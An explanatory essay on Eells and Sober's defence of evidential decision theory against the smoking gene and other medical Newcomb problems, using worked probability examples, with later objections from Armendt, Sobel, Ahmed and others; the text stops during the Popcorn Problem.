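# Eells and Sober's "Common Causes and Decision Theory" and medical Newcomb problems

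## The smoking gene, two decision theories and common causes

*Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), by the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, defends evidential decision theory against apparent counterexamples in which an act and a bad outcome share a cause. The theory says, roughly, that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Eells had defended it in 1982 on the assumption that the two effects of a common cause are no longer correlated once the cause is given. The joint paper drops that assumption and relies on premises about rational deliberation. Eells and Sober thought these premises were weak enough to make the argument a strong justification of the theory.

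Philosophers call the troublesome cases medical Newcomb problems. In each, a common cause produces both an act and an illness, so the act is a symptom of the illness but not its cause. The standard example, smoking and lung cancer, comes from a real controversy.

### Fisher's hypothesis

In 1957 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher wrote to the *British Medical Journal* to protest its call for publicity about the dangers of cigarettes. In these letters, printed as *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, he described two ways smoking and lung cancer could be correlated without smoking causing the cancer. A pre-cancerous condition, with its chronic inflammation, might lead people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be influenced by a common cause, "in this case the individual genotype".

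A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher added figures on German twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 per cent of identical pairs and 51 per cent of fraternal pairs, and he concluded that genes have a considerable influence on whether and what people smoke. The twin data bear on only half of the hypothesis, the link from genes to smoking. Fisher expected the same genes to affect lung cancer too, but he did not show that they do.

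He claimed only that nobody had yet ruled out the possibility. Later research did rule it out as an explanation of the correlation and showed that smoking causes lung cancer. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) mentions animal experiments, as well as studies of twins and measured genotypes that found the genetic contribution too small to explain the association.

The philosophers' example is hypothetical and goes further than Fisher did. In it, a gene disposes its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer, smoking does not cause cancer, and the person deciding whether to smoke knows all this. Many authors now write of a "lesion" instead of a gene. By the time of Brad Armendt's dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), "Fisher's smoking gene problem" was, like Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a well-known counterexample to evidential decision theories.

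### What an act is worth

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both direct an agent to maximise a weighted average of utilities. They differ over the weights. Take a decision between two acts, with two possible states of the world, S1 and S2. Let u(A & S) be the utility of doing A when S holds, and let Pr stand for the agent's own degrees of belief. EDT, which Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), weights outcomes by their probability given the act:

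V(A) = Pr(S1 | A) × u(A & S1) + Pr(S2 | A) × u(A & S2)

CDT weights outcomes by what the agent believes the act would bring about. Where the acts have no causal influence on the states, this comes to using the plain probabilities of the states, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, does:

U(A) = Pr(S1) × u(A & S1) + Pr(S2) × u(A & S2)

The proviso about influence matters because a student who treats "I will pass" and "I will fail" as states, and gives them the same probability whether or not she studies, will conclude that studying is wasted effort. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, and David Lewis worked out more general versions of CDT around 1980. These versions agree wherever a case meets their background assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The letters V and U come from Gibbard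 and Harper. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's ends.

Now suppose that half the population carries the smoking gene. Of the carriers 80 per cent smoke, and of the others 20 per cent. A carrier's chance of cancer is 0.8 and a non-carrier's 0.1, whatever either of them does. Smoking is worth +1 and cancer −100, which gives these utilities:

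| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | +1 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

An agent who takes herself to be a typical member of the population begins with a probability of 0.5 that she has the gene. Smoking would be evidence that she has it, and abstaining evidence that she does not. By Bayes's theorem:

Pr(gene | smoke) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Pr(gene | abstain) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

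From these follow the probabilities of cancer given each act, and then the evidential values:

Pr(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

Pr(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

V(smoke) = 0.66 × (−99) + 0.34 × 1 = −65

V(abstain) = 0.24 × (−100) + 0.76 × 0 = −24

For CDT the only probability needed is the overall one, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, since neither act affects it:

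U(smoke) = 0.45 × (−99) + 0.55 × 1 = −44

U(abstain) = 0.45 × (−100) + 0.55 × 0 = −45

EDT favors abstaining by a wide margin, while CDT favors smoking by exactly the value she gets from the pleasure of smoking. That margin would be 1 whether the probability of cancer were 0.01 or 0.99.

### Why "abstain" looks like bad advice

Most people who consider the case side with CDT. Cavalcanti (2009), who argues against CDT in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, still calls smoking the intuitively correct prescription for most people. The reason is that the agent already has the gene or already lacks it, so abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her chance of cancer. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes abstaining as a way of suppressing evidence of the illness without making it any less likely, which would make sense for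 someone who minded knowing about cancer more than having it.

A doctor who had seen the agent's genetic test and cared only for her welfare would advise her to smoke, whatever the result. If the agent has the gene, smoking is worth −79 to her and abstaining −80. If she lacks it, smoking is worth −9 and abstaining −10. The agent can work out what the doctor would advise without asking.

That last step assumes that an act which is better in every possible state is also better when the agent does not know the state. Arif Ahmed, a later defender of EDT, rejects this assumption in a passage that Neal (2026) quotes and disputes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Ahmed argues that before the test, the agent's act is a symptom of what she cares about, and after the test it no longer is. She therefore faces two different problems, and insisting that they must have the same answer begs the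 question against EDT. This reply is consistent, but it does little to make abstaining look sensible, because the agent still gives something up for no benefit.

An evidentialist can accept that verdict and recommend abstaining anyway, or deny that EDT, properly applied, leads to it. Eells and Sober took the second course. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, pointed out that CDT is superfluous if EDT gives the correct answer wherever a theory of rational choice is relevant.

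### Newcomb's problem

The medical cases take their name from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. If she thinks the forecast is 90 per cent reliable, as in Huttegger's version, the evidential value of taking only the opaque box is $900,000 and that of taking both is $101,000, so by EDT she should take only the opaque box. But the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and in either case both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so by CDT she should take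 both.

Nozick reported that the people he asked about Newcomb's problem split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), readers who wrote to Martin Gardner about his *Scientific American* column on it favoured one box by five to two. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent took both and 31.2 per cent took one. Those who write about the smoking case do not think it has caused comparable disagreement. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, chose it as a teaching example because it is relatively uncontroversial, and kept Newcomb's "far more controversial" problem for the end.

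Neal uses the causal story to explain why two problems of the same form strike people so differently. With the gene, there are only two possibilities and the causal structure is known, so people can picture each possibility and see that smoking is better in both. In a Newcomb problem that could really occur, many influences, most of them unknown, would affect both the agent's choice and the predictor's data. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians in which church membership, reading or even bowling scores might help the predictor. Faced with that much uncertainty, some people slip into what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking" and reason as though their choice could still affect the contents of the box.

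Neal takes both boxes, and this diagnosis treats one-boxing as an error that needs explaining. One-boxers can point to other differences between Newcomb's problem and the gene case. Most people who took one box got a million dollars, whereas nobody in the gene case lowered their risk of cancer by abstaining. The predictor also forecasts the choice itself, however the agent reasons. A gene only inclines people towards smoking, so the statistics for smokers in general may not apply to someone who has thought the matter through.

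The medical cases are therefore harder for EDT than Newcomb's problem itself, because a philosopher who accepts one-boxing still has to respond to the smoking gene case.

### Screening off and two kinds of fork

How much trouble the gene makes for EDT depends on how exactly a common cause is related to its effects. The basic notion here is screening off, a term that Hans Reichenbach introduced in *The Direction of Time* (1956). C screens off A from B when, once C is given, A makes no further difference to the probability of B:

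Pr(B | A & C) = Pr(B | C)

In a row of dominoes, whether someone pushed the first one is good evidence about whether the last one fell. But if we already know that the middle one fell, learning about the push gives us no more evidence about the last. Provided Pr(A & C) is above zero, we can also write the same condition as Pr(A & B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C), which shows that A and B are independent given C.

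A common cause can screen off its effects from each other in just this way. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings on a storm. The mercury is a useful sign for someone who has no other access to the pressure, and useless to someone who knows it. Reichenbach called the pattern a conjunctive fork: two effects that are correlated overall but independent given the cause, and also given its absence. In the statement given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the probability of C lies strictly between 0 and 1, and four conditions hold:

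1. Pr(A & B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)
2. Pr(A & B | not-C) = Pr(A | not-C) × Pr(B | not-C)
3. Pr(A | C) > Pr(A | not-C)
4. Pr(B | C) > Pr(B | not-C)

Together these entail that A and B are positively correlated. A little algebra gives the size of the effect:

Pr(A & B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B) = Pr(C) × Pr(not-C) × [Pr(A | C) − Pr(A | not-C)] × [Pr(B | C) − Pr(B | not-C)]

Conditions 3 and 4 make both brackets positive, so the whole expression is positive. The smoking example is a conjunctive fork, and its value for the expression is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105. Smokers who get cancer make up 33 per cent of the population, compared with the 22.5 per cent there would be if smoking and cancer were independent.

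All of that excess comes from the gene. An agent who knew whether she carried it would learn nothing more about her risk of cancer from her own smoking, so EDT would favour smoking by one point, as CDT does. Eells's earlier defence relied on this fact, with the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires (the "metatickle") taking the place of a genetic test.

But not every common cause behaves like air pressure. Wesley Salmon, in a 1978 address that Eells and Sober cite, drew attention to what he called interactive forks, in which the two effects stay correlated even when the cause is given:

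Pr(A & B | C) > Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

His example is a pool shot. The balls are placed so that if the object ball drops into one corner pocket, the cue ball will almost certainly roll into the other. Suppose the shot gives each ball an even chance of going in. If the two results were independent given the shot, both balls would go in a quarter of the time. But both go in nearly half the time, because the collision links their paths, though neither ball's fall causes the other's.

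In the pool case, "the shot" is too coarse a description of the cause, and specifying the cue ball's exact speed and angle would restore the screening off. Salmon also discussed the scattering of a photon by an electron, where conservation of energy correlates the two particles' energies after the collision. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, there is no finer description of the cause that would remove this correlation.

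Suppose now that carriers of the smoking gene still have a 0.8 chance of cancer as a group, but the chance is 0.85 for carriers who smoke and 0.6 for those who abstain. Smoking still does nothing to cause the disease. If the agent knows she has the gene and thinks herself an otherwise typical carrier, EDT gives −84 for smoking and −60 for abstaining, while CDT gives −79 and −80. The two theories still disagree, even though she is certain that the common cause is present. Eells's 1982 defence could not handle this kind of case because it assumed a conjunctive fork.

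## How Eells and Sober make the two theories agree

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells argued that EDT gives the correct prescriptions in the supposed counterexamples, and that CDT and the principle of dominance (choose an act that is better in every possible state) give the same ones. On his account, EDT too recommends smoking in the smoking case, once the agent takes account of what she knows about herself. The conjunctive fork enters late in this argument.

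### The metatickle argument

An older reply to the medical cases relied on bodily sensations. The book's chapter *A general defense of PMCEU* illustrates it with a lesion that leads people to eat a lot of cholesterol and also hardens their arteries. (PMCEU is the "principle of maximizing conditional expected utility", Eells's name for EDT's rule.) Suppose the lesion affects diet by producing a tickle in the taste buds, and a man who knows this notices whether he has the tickle. He then knows whether he has the lesion before he orders. Either way, his risk of hardened arteries is the same whatever he eats, so EDT recommends the eggs benedict.

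Not every common cause need produce a tickle. But a rational agent always has beliefs and desires, and Eells used these instead. A gene does not make a rational person smoke by moving her arm. It gives her certain beliefs and desires, perhaps a strong liking for tobacco, and she smokes because of them. Suppose she believes that the gene works in this way, and suppose she knows what her beliefs and desires are. Let R be the proposition that describes them. By her lights, people with the same R are equally likely to smoke whether they have the gene or not:

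Pr(smoke | gene & R) = Pr(smoke | no gene & R)

By Bayes's theorem, the act is then no evidence about the gene:

Pr(gene | smoke & R) = Pr(gene | abstain & R) = Pr(gene | R)

R may itself be strong evidence that she has the gene. But she has that evidence before she acts, and she cannot get rid of it by abstaining. Suppose that her liking for tobacco puts her probability of having the gene at 0.8. With the earlier figures, her probability of cancer is 0.66 on either act:

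V(smoke) = 0.66 × (−99) + 0.34 × 1 = −65

V(abstain) = 0.66 × (−100) + 0.34 × 0 = −66

Abstaining scored −24 before she took R into account, because most abstainers lack the gene. But among people with her desires, abstainers are as likely to have the gene as smokers. CDT now also gives −65 for smoking and −66 for abstaining, since a causal decision theorist who knows R should take it into account too. If the probability of the gene given R were 0.2, both theories would give −23 for smoking and −24 for abstaining.

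Causal notions enter this argument only through the agent's beliefs. Her view of how the gene works shapes her probabilities, so EDT's formula needs no causal terms. Eells thought that a successful defence of this kind would have important advantages over the causal approach. He admitted that his first set of assumptions was idealized, and later replaced it with a weaker set that covers any number of states and acts.

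### How the agent comes to know R

In papers of 1984 and 1985, Eells turned to the process of deliberation, in an account that Sobel describes in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986). An agent calculates the evidential values of her acts and begins to lean towards one of them. She then recalculates the values, treating the lean as new information, and adjusts the lean. She repeats this until her values, probabilities and inclinations stop changing. Eells held that by then her acts would be probabilistically independent of anything she believed they did not influence.

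In the smoking case, her first calculation favours abstaining. Once she notices that she is leaning that way, she already has whatever evidence her inclinations can provide about her genes, so the act itself adds less. If Eells was right, the act eventually adds no evidence, and the calculation favours smoking by the one point given for its pleasure. Sobel granted for the sake of argument that the act becomes evidentially independent of the genes, but objected that this independence does not always lead to the right act.

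This account asks a good deal of the agent, and Eells acknowledged that a decision theory should ideally be usable by less sophisticated people. But he did not think that the demand fell on EDT alone. Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, presented a problem in which, he argued, CDT also goes wrong unless the agent attends to metatickles. Armendt gives a simpler version, due to Eells and William Harper, in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C:

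| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not-C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

CDT's recommendation depends on her initial probability that the predictor forecast C. It recommends B if that probability is below one third, C if it is between one third and one half, and A if it is above one half. But if she settles on A, she has reason to think the forecast was not-C, and B then looks better. If she settles on C, A looks better. Only B is ratifiable, meaning she would still prefer it after learning that she had chosen it. Eells and Harper took B to be the right answer whatever her initial probabilities.

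Armendt disagreed. He thought that an agent who starts with a probability that favours A should choose A, and that if she learns something while deliberating, she can put it into CDT's formula like any other information. Even if Eells was right about this example, EDT depends more on self-knowledge than CDT does in the medical cases. CDT recommends smoking whether or not the agent knows R, while EDT recommends it only if she knows R or something else that has the same effect.

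### Where the 1982 argument needed a conjunctive fork

So far the argument has shown only that, given R, smoking is no evidence of the gene. The agent minds about cancer, and her probability of cancer given an act has two parts:

Pr(cancer | act & R) = Pr(gene | act & R) × Pr(cancer | gene & act & R) + Pr(no gene | act & R) × Pr(cancer | no gene & act & R)

Knowing R makes the probability of the gene the same for both acts. It does not by itself do the same for the probability of cancer among people with the gene. For that, Eells relied on the conjunctive fork. (Strictly, the fork has to be conjunctive among people who share her R.)

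In the interactive fork at the end of the last section, the chance of cancer was 0.85 for carriers who smoke and 0.6 for carriers who abstain. Suppose the same figures hold among people with her R, and that R again puts the probability of the gene at 0.8. Then:

Pr(cancer | smoke & R) = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70

Pr(cancer | abstain & R) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

EDT gives −69 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, while CDT still favours smoking by one point. The metatickle removes the link between the act and the gene, but not the link between the act and the cancer.

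Eells could have replied that every common cause, like the pool shot, forms a conjunctive fork when we describe it in enough detail. But then a theory of rational choice would depend on a disputed thesis about causation, and Salmon's example of the photon and the electron counts against that thesis.

### From common causes to deliberation

In 1984, Eells had an unpublished manuscript called "Common Causes and Decision Theory" under his name alone. Sober commented on a draft of Eells's 1985 paper, and the two had already written *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity* (1983) together. It gives a sufficient condition for causal chains to be transitive, so that the first link counts as a cause of the last, and discusses how this bears on Newcomb's problem.

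In 1986 Eells and Sober shifted their focus from the common cause to how a rational agent comes to act. The gene leads to the act only indirectly, through R. The gene, R and cancer may form an interactive fork, in which R and cancer are more closely linked than the gene alone can explain. But someone who knows R has already taken that link into account. If nothing connected with cancer affects the act except through R, the act gives them no further evidence about cancer.

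An invented example, with numbers that are not Eells and Sober's, shows how this can happen. Among carriers of the gene, half have a strong desire to smoke (R1) and half a weak one (R0). The chance of cancer is 0.9 for carriers with the strong desire and 0.6 for those with the weak one, perhaps because the gene is more active in some people than in others. Of those with the strong desire 90 per cent smoke, and of those with the weak desire 10 per cent, whatever their prospects of cancer. For a thousand carriers this gives:

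| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire (R1) | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Weak desire (R0) | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
| All carriers | 500 | 435 | 500 | 315 |

Among carriers as a whole, 87 per cent of smokers and 63 per cent of abstainers get cancer. The gene therefore does not screen off smoking from cancer, and the fork is interactive. For an agent who knew only that she had the gene, EDT would assign −86 to smoking and −63 to abstaining, while CDT would assign −74 and −75.

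Within each of the first two rows, however, smokers and abstainers get cancer at the same rate. If an agent also knows that her desire is strong, both theories assign −89 to smoking and −90 to abstaining. If she knows it is weak, both assign −59 to smoking and −60 to abstaining.

In this example, all the remaining correlation runs through the desire. That would change if the gene sometimes made people smoke after they had decided not to, and mostly those who were going to get cancer. Two carriers with the same desire could then differ in their risk, and which of them smoked would be evidence of the difference. So whether an interactive fork is a problem for EDT depends on whether anything connected with the outcome can affect the act without going through R.

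### The premises

Armendt picks out three key ideas in the defence, which he draws from Eells's own work and the joint paper:

1. A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her rational deliberation, and she knows this.
2. She is aware of her beliefs, desires and deliberation, either fully or well enough. She may become aware of them by watching herself deliberate.
3. Her act may fail to match her choice, and she may know it. But if she takes her problem to be one in which using decision theory has a point, she must believe that such slips are symmetric.

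If the premise about choice holds, the gene can affect her decision only through R. The premise about self-knowledge ensures that she can use R when she works out the values of her acts. Together, the two premises are meant to guarantee that, given R, her choice is no evidence about the outcome.

EDT evaluates acts, however, and an act can differ from the choice behind it, as when someone chooses to abstain and then absent-mindedly accepts a cigarette. Eells and Sober handle such slips with the premise that the agent believes the direction of a slip is "random with respect to the outcome" (quoted in Armendt).

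### From choices to acts

The following proof is a reconstruction from Armendt's description of the argument, and Eells and Sober's own steps may differ. Let A be smoking, O be cancer, and ch(A) and ch(not-A) be the choices to smoke and to abstain. Assume that the agent makes exactly one of these choices, and that given R she assigns each choice, each act and each outcome a probability above zero. She must therefore know R without yet being certain what she will choose.

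The premises about choice and self-knowledge make the choice independent of the outcome, given R:

Pr(ch(A) | O & R) = Pr(ch(A) | R)

The same holds for ch(not-A). The premise about slips makes the act independent of the outcome once the choice is also given:

Pr(A | ch(A) & O & R) = Pr(A | ch(A) & R)

Pr(A | ch(not-A) & O & R) = Pr(A | ch(not-A) & R)

Someone who smokes has either chosen to smoke and done so, or chosen to abstain and slipped. Among people who are going to get cancer, the probability of smoking is therefore:

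Pr(A | O & R) = Pr(A | ch(A) & O & R) × Pr(ch(A) | O & R) + Pr(A | ch(not-A) & O & R) × Pr(ch(not-A) | O & R)

By the equalities above, we can drop O from every term on the right:

Pr(A | O & R) = Pr(A | ch(A) & R) × Pr(ch(A) | R) + Pr(A | ch(not-A) & R) × Pr(ch(not-A) | R) = Pr(A | R)

So cancer makes no difference to the probability of smoking, given R. Independence works in both directions, so smoking makes no difference to the probability of cancer:

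Pr(O | A & R) = Pr(O | R) = Pr(O | not-A & R)

EDT's weights are now the unconditional probabilities that CDT uses when the act has no influence on the outcome. The two theories therefore assign the same values to the acts and make the same recommendation. The proof does not involve the gene, so it holds whether or not the gene screens off smoking from cancer.

This works even if slips are common and happen more often after one choice than the other. Suppose that, given R, the agent has a 0.6 chance of choosing to smoke. She fails to carry out a choice to smoke 5 per cent of the time and a choice to abstain 30 per cent of the time. Her chance of smoking is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. If the slips have nothing to do with cancer, that chance is the same whether or not she is going to get cancer, so smoking is no evidence about whether she will.

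Armendt states a different condition, in the terms of Eells's earlier work. Where CC is the state correlated with the act, such as having the gene, it reads:

Pr(A & ch(not-A) & R & CC) = Pr(not-A & ch(A) & R & CC)

A matching equation applies when the state is absent. Among carriers who share her R, as many people choose to abstain but then smoke as choose to smoke but then abstain, so the slips cancel out and the number who smoke equals the number who chose to. The same balance holds among non-carriers. Smoking is therefore exactly as good evidence of the gene as choosing to smoke, which is no evidence of it given R.

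The agent whose slips were 5 and 30 per cent violates this condition, since she slips into abstaining 3 per cent of the time and into smoking 12 per cent of the time. Her act is still no evidence, so Armendt's condition is sufficient but not necessary. He also gives a weaker condition that is necessary if the choice is independent of the state given R. The rate of slips into smoking minus the rate of slips into abstaining must be the same among people in the state as among everyone with R. For her, the difference is 9 percentage points in both groups.

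### Why slips should be random

Eells and Sober gave two considerations in favour of the premise about slips. We may assume that the agent thinks standards of rational decision apply to her problem. She should not think so if she believes that, whatever she decides, something will make her act agree with the outcome that actually obtains. Someone who was bound to smoke if she was going to get cancer, and to abstain if she was not, could not follow any decision theory's advice, so if EDT gives her bad advice, that is hardly a serious objection to EDT.

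These considerations rule out only the extreme case. Suppose instead that some factor overrides her choice part of the time. Let R again put her probability of cancer at 0.66, and let her be equally likely to choose either act. In a proportion s of cases something makes her smoke if she is going to get cancer and abstain if she is not, and in the rest she does what she chose. Then:

Pr(cancer | smoke & R) = 0.66 × (1 + s) / (1 + 0.32 × s)

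Pr(cancer | abstain & R) = 0.66 × (1 − s) / (1 − 0.32 × s)

If the factor never overrides her choice, her probability of cancer is 0.66 whether she smokes or abstains, and EDT favours smoking by one point. If it overrides her choice in one case in ten, the probability is about 0.70 if she smokes and 0.61 if she abstains, and EDT gives roughly −69 for smoking and −61 for abstaining. If it always overrides her choice, she is certain of cancer if she smokes and certain of avoiding it if she abstains, so EDT gives −99 and 0.

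Eells and Sober accepted that CDT may give the right answer in intermediate cases, where such a factor sometimes causes the irrational act. They thought this posed little threat to EDT, because CDT does better only to the extent that the agent should not have applied standards of rational decision. In the example, the distortion in EDT's values does grow with the share of cases in which her choice makes no difference. But EDT's recommendation changes abruptly when her choice is overridden in just over one case in a hundred, and at that point she still does what she chose almost 99 per cent of the time. Armendt doubted that the point of using decision theory comes in degrees of this kind.

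## Where the argument can fail

### Slips that are not random

Bas van Fraassen devised a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which slips are far from random. Two prisoners must each decide separately whether to confess. In Sobel's version of the case, the utilities are −4 each if both confess and −1 each if neither does. If only one confesses, she gets 0 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does. But the prisoners are so alike that each takes her own choice as strong evidence of the other's, and EDT seems to recommend silence.

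The metatickle deals with the case so far, because once a prisoner knows R, her choice gives her no further evidence about the other's. Van Fraassen added that either prisoner might fail to carry out her choice, and that whatever makes one slip is likely to make the other slip too. Armendt points out that such slips do not depend on beliefs, desires and deliberation alone, so no amount of self-knowledge will remove this correlation.

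Suppose that, given R, a prisoner is 99 per cent sure that she will choose to confess, and equally sure that the other will. The two choices are independent, but in one case in ten something makes both prisoners do the opposite of what they chose. If she stays silent, the most likely explanation is that her choice was reversed, in which case the other prisoner's probably was too. The probability that the other confesses is 0.99 if she confesses and 0.09 if she does not. EDT therefore favours silence, with an expected value of about −1.8, compared with −4.0 for confessing.

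The case persuaded Jeffrey that ratifiability could not save EDT in every case. Sobel accepted that such a case was possible but found it implausible. A stroke or a secret dose of sodium pentothal might prevent a prisoner from carrying out her decision, but it is hard to see why this would happen to her when, and only when, it happened to the other prisoner.

The smoking gene needs no such coincidence, since a gene that makes people want cigarettes might also weaken their resolve. Suppose that, given R, the gene and the choice to smoke each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent. Someone who chooses to abstain slips into smoking 10 per cent of the time if she has the gene and 2 per cent of the time if she does not. There are no other slips. With the earlier cancer risks:

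Pr(gene | smoke & R) = 0.275 / 0.53 = 0.519

Pr(gene | abstain & R) = 0.225 / 0.47 = 0.479

Pr(cancer | smoke & R) = 0.519 × 0.8 + 0.481 × 0.1 = 0.463

Pr(cancer | abstain & R) = 0.479 × 0.8 + 0.521 × 0.1 = 0.435

Smoking raises the probability of cancer by about 0.028, which lowers expected utility by 2.8, while the gain from smoking is only 1. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, with an expected utility of −43.5 against −45.3 for smoking, while CDT still favours smoking by one point. Yet this agent does what she chose 97 per cent of the time. EDT would recommend smoking again only if the slip rate among carriers fell below about 5 per cent.

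Armendt's criticism applies directly to the agent whose slips favour smoking. Neither act is close to inevitable for her, so by Armendt's standard decision theory applies to her problem. Even if it applies only to a degree, as Eells and Sober held, EDT still fails in problems where that degree is considerable. Armendt also notes that the agent must keep believing her slips are random while she watches herself deliberate. People who have tried to give up smoking may have learned that such slips are not random.

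Ahmed gives a better reply in a footnote to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). If the gene interferes between intention and act, the agent does not really choose between smoking and not smoking. Her options are more like trying to smoke and not smoking, and trying to smoke is no evidence of the gene. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the footnote in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* and agrees.

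In the example, all the evidence comes from people who chose to abstain. Five in six of those who slipped have the gene, so those who managed to abstain are slightly less likely than average to have it. Someone who chooses to smoke has the same 0.45 chance of cancer as someone who chooses to abstain. If we evaluate the choices instead of the acts, EDT gives −44 for choosing to smoke and −44.94 for choosing to abstain. The extra 0.06 is the pleasure of the occasional slip. Evaluating choices also works for van Fraassen's prisoners. With the figures above, trying to confess is worth −3.7 and trying to stay silent is worth −8.9.

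This makes the premise about slips unnecessary, without requiring the claim that decision theory does not apply to the agent. It also fits Jeffrey's idea of an act as something the agent can make true if she pleases, since someone who may slip cannot quite make it true that she abstains. But the argument then depends entirely on the other two premises, which have to ensure that the choice itself is not evidence.

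### Does a rational agent know her own mind?

Armendt doubts both premises. He challenges the premise about choice by imagining an agent who believes that, in a random 1 per cent of her decisions, space aliens influence the choice itself in ways that do not wholly depend on her beliefs and desires. She cannot detect this in advance, so even in the other 99 per cent she does not know that her choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. It would be absurd to conclude that decision theory applies to none of her problems. Still, the aliens are a problem for EDT only if she thinks their influence is correlated with something she cares about, as van Fraassen's slips are.

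The premise about self-knowledge is more vulnerable. David Lewis, in a passage Huttegger quotes, conceded that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover a partly rational agent, who may be unable to tell exactly how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts. Armendt denies that rationality requires extensive self-knowledge, though he doesn't deny that people can have it.

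An agent who is "fully-enough aware" of her desires, in Armendt's phrase, may need to be very nearly certain of them before EDT recommends smoking. Suppose that people with a strong desire to smoke have a 0.66 chance of cancer and 90 per cent of them smoke, while people with a weak desire have a 0.24 chance and 10 per cent of them smoke. The utilities are as before. An agent is 99 per cent sure that her desire is strong. If she smokes, she will be surer still. If she abstains, the probability that she has misjudged herself rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, which lowers her probability of cancer to 0.625. EDT then gives −65.0 for smoking and −62.5 for abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. She would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure that her desire is strong before it recommended smoking.

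Ahmed suggests that an agent could not apply decision theory at all without full information about her credences and utilities. Schwarz reports that Ahmed cites Paul Horwich for this. Horwich was an ally of the evidential side. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), he rejected CDT partly for its complexity and partly for what he saw as an arbitrary bias about time.

Schwarz thinks the suggestion is confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose an act that maximises expected utility relative to the beliefs and desires she actually has. She could do this every time while knowing nothing about them, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The axioms of preference behind Jeffrey's theory do not imply this self-knowledge either.

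The disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. Schwarz treats it as a standard for judging choices, while Huttegger, answering Lewis, treats it as a guide. Huttegger argues that we should compare the best versions of both theories if we want to know which guides agents better, and that an agent guided by a theory must have access to the numbers it uses. He adds that CDT is demanding too, because it requires her to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He also argues that her self-knowledge need not be conscious, borrowing Robert Stalnaker's point that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

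On this reading Horwich's claim is plausible, but it limits the defence. Eells and Sober would have shown only that EDT gives good advice to someone who can work out its values accurately, leaving open whether it judges everyone else's choices correctly. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* observes that people are in fact uncertain about their own credences, utilities and available acts, so the defence leaves out many people. Ahmed also has an argument that needs less self-knowledge.

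### The Popcorn Problem

The argument may fail even for an agent with perfect self-knowledge. In the smoking case, smoking is better by one point in every state, so the agent's final probability of cancer does not matter as long as it is the same for both acts. Sobel saw that Newcomb-like problems need not have an act that is better in every state.

In his Popcorn Problem, a woman at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided not to go and look. She also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. She considers herself highly suggestible and is nearly sure that she will change her mind if the sign is flashing, and not otherwise. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn. Sobel ranks the outcomes only from "very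 good" to "very bad", but we can give them numbers:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Suppose there is popcorn on 50 of a thousand such evenings, and she goes on 45 of those 50 and on 5 of the other 950. The probability of popcorn is 0.05 overall, 0.9 if she goes and about 0.005 if she stays. CDT gives −9 for going and −0.25 for staying. EDT gives 8 for going and almost 0 for staying.

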